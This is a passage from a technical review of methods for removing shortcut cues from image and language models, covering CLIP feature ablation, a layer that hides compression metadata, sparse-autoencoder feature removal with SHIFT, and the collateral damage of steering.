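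CFKD also improved networks trained on data with no correlation between cue and label. Bender and colleagues suggest that the oracle passed on knowledge about other, unknown cues. It may also have taught the networks more about the task itself, which would raise average group accuracy without removing any shortcut. RR-ClArC improved networks similarly on this data after an extensive search for settings, so some of the gain may come from further training alone.

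An independent replication would help, because Sidney Bender developed CFKD and both people who wrote the 2026 comparison also worked on the 2025 paper. The two papers report identical CFKD scores for the four symmetric datasets and follicles, so these appear to be the same results published twice. DFR's scores differ by 8.7 points on symmetric Camelyon17 and 9.4 on follicles. Even the uncorrected network scored 65.9% on follicles in one paper and 72.5% in the other. Since scores vary this much between two papers from the same group, methods only a few points apart could easily rank differently in another laboratory.

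## Correcting large pretrained models

Delzer and Bender corrected small networks that each had one task, whereas CLIP's image vectors serve many tasks, often for developers who didn't train the model. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that a known flaw can persist in such a model because new versions take time to appear and retraining is expensive. Developers can correct each classifier they build on the vectors, but they have to repeat the correction for every new task, so Kauffmann and colleagues recommend correcting the shared model.

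A correction to the shared model affects every classifier built on it, and it can harm some of them. For example, removing CLIP's ability to read may keep printed words from misleading a classifier that sorts trucks by type, but it also affects classifiers that need those words, such as one that sorts medicine packets by brand.

### Removing CLIP's response to text

Kauffmann and colleagues tried this on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which had lost accuracy on trucks when they added a logo to every image. They removed the feature maps (the grids that record learned patterns) in an early layer that responded most to text, and did not change the method for training the truck classifier.

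| Image vectors from | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without the text-responsive maps | 85.2% | 85.0% |

The logo now lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points instead of 4.5, and accuracy on the original images has not fallen. That is a good result for such a simple repair, especially since two of the eight classes are police vans and fire engines, which often have words painted on them. But trucks are a weak test of what CLIP lost, because their shape usually identifies them. A task that depends on reading, such as telling medicine packets apart, would show the loss.

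They repaired the defect detectors that relied on image noise in a similar way, by blurring each photograph before it reaches the detector. With the better resizing method, blurring raised the F1 score of D2Neighbors from 0.80 to 0.93 and that of PatchCore from 0.85 to 0.96. Both also improved slightly on the original photographs. Blurring would presumably make detection worse if the defects were hairline scratches.

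### Training a layer to hide camera traces

Stojnić and colleagues left the pretrained model frozen and added one linear layer, f, on top of it, since faint traces of compression and camera settings aren't confined to a few feature maps that could be deleted. The layer turns each image vector x into a new vector f(x) of the same length. They trained f against a linear classifier, h, that predicts the image's JPEG settings from f(x). They recompressed the ImageNet photographs themselves, so they knew the settings without having to label the images by hand.

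Training alternates between two steps.

1. Freeze the layer and train the classifier to predict the JPEG settings.
2. Freeze the classifier and train the layer to make those predictions as uninformative as possible.

The second step combines three losses, each of which the layer tries to make small:

- −f(x) · x, which keeps the new vector close to the original one.
- f(x) · f(y), where x and y are images with the same JPEG settings. This pushes apart images that might otherwise look similar because of their compression.
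- −H(h(f(x))), where H is the entropy of the classifier's prediction, −Σ p log p over the possible settings. With four settings, the entropy is 0 if the classifier is certain and log 4, about 1.39, if it gives each setting 25%.

Without the first loss, the layer could maximize entropy by returning zeros for every image, which would also erase all other information. The steps alternate because traces hidden from one classifier may still be detectable by another.

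A linear layer can erase information only by mapping some directions to zero. If it merely shrinks them, a new classifier can in principle scale them back up. Shrinking still helps where a system compares vectors by similarity, since a shrunken direction contributes little to the comparison. It is therefore useful that the researchers checked both whether a freshly trained classifier could read the metadata and whether the metadata interfered with a nearest-neighbour search.

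Both kinds of sensitivity fell consistently across vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP, classifiers trained on labels, and the DINO models. The models recognized what the images showed as well as before or slightly better. Although the layer was trained only on JPEG settings, the models also became less sensitive to other metadata. The layer helped many of the models on altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and corrupted photographs, and it helped the most sensitive models most. It sometimes hurt DINOv2, which had little sensitivity to remove.

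Stojnić and colleagues found a simpler remedy for models that have not yet been trained. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey, which made it much less sensitive to both compression and camera settings. Blurring alone reduced sensitivity to processing such as compression but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. With all three changes, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renderings, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches.

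Training on generated images doesn't seem to avoid the problem. The researchers found that models trained on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same JPEG settings, were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as models trained on real photographs. Stable Diffusion had apparently learned to imitate the traces of compression and resizing in its own training data, along with their links to what the pictures show.

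### Why the same sensitivity helps to detect generated images

A generated picture of a dog can have the same content as a photograph of one, and the two may differ only in fine pixel structure, which a network that encodes only content would not capture. Other researchers had found that CLIP's vectors separate generated images from real ones well, and Stojnić and colleagues suspected that sensitivity to metadata partly explains this.

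They tested the idea on the networks from their compression experiment, classifying each image as real or generated according to its nearest neighbour in the network's vector space. The network trained on unaltered ImageNet averaged 57.3% over 19 sets of images. Networks that had learned a strong link between JPEG settings and classes did noticeably better.

This supports the explanation, but 57.3% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing on balanced sets, and results from a network trained on ImageNet may not hold for CLIP. Adding the corrective layer to CLIP and repeating the detection test would test the explanation more directly. If detection got worse, developers could leave the layer off for that task, since the underlying model is unchanged. They would again have to decide task by task, but choosing between two sets of vectors is much less work than designing a new correction.

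### Splitting a model's activity into features

These repairs required someone to know what to remove, text in one case and compression in the other. A **sparse autoencoder** offers a way to look through what a model represents without naming a cue first. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. Training keeps this error small and penalizes the total strength of the features, so that most of them are zero for any given input.

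Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the list of features gives the direction (1, 0) for print, (0, 1) for trucks and (0.6, 0.8) for snow. An activation of (1.2, 1.6) could mean print at strength 1.2 and trucks at strength 1.6, or snow at strength 2. Both reproduce the activation exactly, but their total strengths are 2.8 and 2, so the penalty is lower for snow. Looking at single neurons reveals so little because one neuron can respond to several features, as the first number here rises with both print and snow.

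A person finds out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They can then remove the feature from the calculation by setting its strength to zero and passing the changed activation to the next layer.

### SHIFT: a person judges each feature

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to correct a classifier whose training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. They trained the classifier to identify professions in short biographies from the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could tell professors from nurses by gender alone. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

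Their method, SHIFT, has four steps.

1. **Find** the features that affect the classifier's loss. The effect of feature i on a biography is the loss with fᵢ set to zero minus the ordinary loss. Calculating this for every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated it from gradients.
2. **Judge** each feature. A person reads the texts that activate it most, looks at the words that it makes more or less likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
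3. **Remove** the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. **Retrain** the classifier on the original data, if necessary.

The first step produced 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. The table shows how often each classifier's answers matched the person's profession and how often they matched the answer predicted from gender alone. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the middle column.

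| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed after human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

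The correction almost eliminated the shortcut. Retraining used the original biographies, in which gender still predicted every label. If the classifier had kept another way to infer gender, as the pitch model kept using the white lines when training penalized the grass, retraining should have strengthened it. Instead, the classifier's predictions matched gender slightly less often, and its worst-group accuracy came close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

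Choosing the features by human judgement also worked as well as, or better than, choosing them with gender labels. Marks and colleagues could not try the same procedure with neurons because they found almost none that a person could interpret.

SHIFT doesn't require advance knowledge of the cue, but the researchers who judged the features had built the dataset around gender. Someone who didn't know what to expect might have kept some of the 55 features they removed. Gender is also easy to recognize in text, since it appears in words such as "she" and "husband". Removing 55 of the 67 features at random would be a useful control, like the arbitrary masks in the tests of marked corrections.

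The autoencoder also misses some of the information in the activations. Its error term accounted for 1–15% of their variance, and a person can't judge a cue hidden there. Each model needs its own autoencoders, which take a lot of computation to train. However, feedback on features requires fewer human judgments, because each one applies to the whole model rather than to a single image, as a feedback mask does.

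### Replacing or guiding the person

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders and extended it to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. A language model, instead of a person, judged the 50 features that seemed most closely connected with the cue. The scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those obtained without its judgements, so the judgements made only a moderate difference to which autoencoders did best. Human judgement may still be needed outside the test, which selected features using information about the cue that a person searching for an unknown shortcut doesn't have.

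Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes unwanted directions while a model learns a new task, rather than removing them from a finished classifier. A person or another model still has to decide which directions are unwanted.

In their 2025 search for shortcuts in CLIP, Dreyer and colleagues obtained 17,455 features that were active often enough to study. A person would need about 48 hours to look at all of them, at ten seconds each. Most also scored low on a measure of how alike their most activating images were, which suggests that a person would struggle to interpret them. Strongly active features, which matter most to predictions, scored higher. To make the review manageable, the researchers had a program flag suspicious features before a person inspected the pictures.

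In their skin cancer classifier, a person found that redness was among the most influential features. After retraining with varied redness, the classifier treated one of the redness features as evidence for melanoma instead of against it. Redness in the lesion itself is valid evidence for melanoma. The shared model did not change, so another classifier built on the same vectors could learn the old rule again.

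### Collateral damage from removing a direction

A repair may fix the images that contain a cue and spoil others. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, tested this for steering, which means changing a model's internal vectors while it is in use, without retraining it. They worked with the final image vectors of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and removed a concept direction v from a vector h with

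h′ = h − (v · h) v

**Collateral damage** is the resulting drop in accuracy on images that lack the concept, where a perfect repair would change nothing. To measure how well removal works on images that do have the concept, the benchmark adds a watermark to clean images and calculates

steering disparity = (clean accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with the watermark)

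If a watermark lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% and removing its direction brings it back up to 88%, the disparity is 2/20, or 0.1. A value of 0 means full recovery, and 1 means removal didn't help.

The table compares four ways of computing the direction. Collateral damage is measured on DINOv2, in percentage points. The last two columns show SigLIP results for two pairings of a watermark with a class.

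| Direction computed from | Damage, faces | Damage, skin lesions | Disparity, husky and cat | Disparity, church and goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (support vector machine) | 0.02 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Difference of averages | 15.3 | 9.02 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Difference of averages, autoencoder features | 16.2 | 9.52 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 16 selected autoencoder features | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

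The difference of averages did the most damage on real photographs but removed the watermarks best, probably because of how the researchers obtained the images. The task on faces was to recognize gender, and the concepts to remove were 39 other attributes in CelebA, many of which are linked to gender. People with beards differ from people without them in much more than the beard, so the difference between their averages also contains gender, and removing it hurts performance on the task. For the watermarks, the researchers had two copies of every image, one with the mark and one without, so everything else cancelled out.

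This also qualifies the favourable result for differences of averages in *From Hope to Safety*, where the researchers had likewise added the cue to the images. On natural data, the method needs examples that differ in little besides the cue. Delzer and Bender advise using a single class for this reason.

The benchmark's formula may also cause some of the damage. It sets the amount of the concept to zero in every image, whereas P-ClArC sets it to the average for images without the cue. If that average isn't zero, the benchmark's version shifts all of those images too.

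Using autoencoder features reduced damage only when the researchers first selected a few relevant ones, and even then the watermark remained mostly effective. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that no measure of how well a direction detects a concept can show whether removing that direction is safe or effective. For example, most directions perfectly detected one kind of image noise and one kind of blur, but removing them recovered at most 7% of the accuracy lost to the noise and 19% of the accuracy lost to the blur. Removing the model's signal that an image is blurred doesn't restore the detail lost to the blur.

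### Who decided what to remove?

Only some of these repairs used human feedback on explanations, and the feedback played different parts.

| Repair | Source of the decision | Human feedback on an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Text-responsive maps, Kauffmann and colleagues | Researchers saw from explanations that CLIP used text, and an automatic ranking chose the maps | Indirectly |
| Layer against metadata, Stojnić and colleagues | JPEG labels produced by a program | No |
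| SHIFT, Marks and colleagues | A person's verdict on each feature | Yes |
| Automatic SHIFT, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* | Information about the cue and a language model's verdicts | No |
| Redness in skin images, Dreyer and colleagues | A person's inspection of the most influential features | Yes |
| Steering, Zaigrajew and colleagues | Labels for each concept | No |

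SHIFT follows the correction loop most closely, since the person's verdicts determine exactly what changes, but it was also tested on the smallest language model. The layer against metadata has the broadest evidence on large image models, but it needed no human judgement beyond the initial choice of cue.

### Does removing one shortcut strengthen others?

Li and colleagues tested general image alterations, alterations aimed at a known cue, methods that use shortcut labels (such as Group DRO and DFR), and methods that guess those labels. They report that even methods designed to combat shortcuts reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on another, a problem they compare in their title to the game Whac-A-Mole. Stojnić and colleagues say their own finding contradicts this, because a correction aimed at JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to the camera.

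One comparison in the watermark tests by Li and colleagues gives mixed evidence for the Whac-A-Mole account. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles, which makes texture a poor guide to the class. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points in the ordinary network and by 52 in the other, as the account predicts. But overall accuracy fell by 26.7 points in the ordinary network and by 17.3 in the other. The carton results come from 50 images, so the 12-point difference between the networks amounts to six images.

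The two-feature model suggests when one cue should replace another. In UrbanCars, the background and the second object are independent cues, each right in 95% of images. If a classifier has only these two cues, the weight on each settles at log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Removing the background leaves the object's weight at 2.94, so the object does not replace the background.

The result changes if a larger network memorizes every image in which either cue contradicts the label. Both cues then match the label in every image that still affects training, so they become interchangeable, like the grass and the white lines. After 1,000 training steps of size 1, each cue has a weight of about 3.7. If a correction holds the background's weight at zero from the start, the object's weight reaches about 6.8. Memorization could therefore produce the Whac-A-Mole effect even with independent cues, although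 it's uncertain whether this happened in the networks that Li and colleagues trained.

Compression, resizing and camera settings all leave traces in the same fine pixel structure, so a network may detect these kinds of metadata with largely the same features. A background and a cow beside a car have no such features in common. If the metadata features are shared, weakening them weakens the network's response to all three kinds. The compression experiment supports this account, since strengthening the link between JPEG settings and classes also made the network encode resizing more strongly.

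Most of the methods that Li and colleagues tested continue training on the class labels, which rewards the network for finding another cue. None of the three losses for the layer against metadata uses class labels, so training the layer doesn't reward finding a replacement. Later training a classifier on the corrected vectors brings that reward back, and a classifier that can no longer use compression could rely on backgrounds or watermarks instead.

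The two findings may both be right, because the studies looked for different replacement shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues checked whether reliance moved to other kinds of metadata, while Li and colleagues checked backgrounds, objects, texture and watermarks. The better accuracy on sketches and artworks makes a large shift to another visible cue less likely, but those tests don't isolate any one cue. To settle the question, researchers could add the layer to CLIP, train classifiers on the corrected vectors, and then change the backgrounds and watermarks in the test images.
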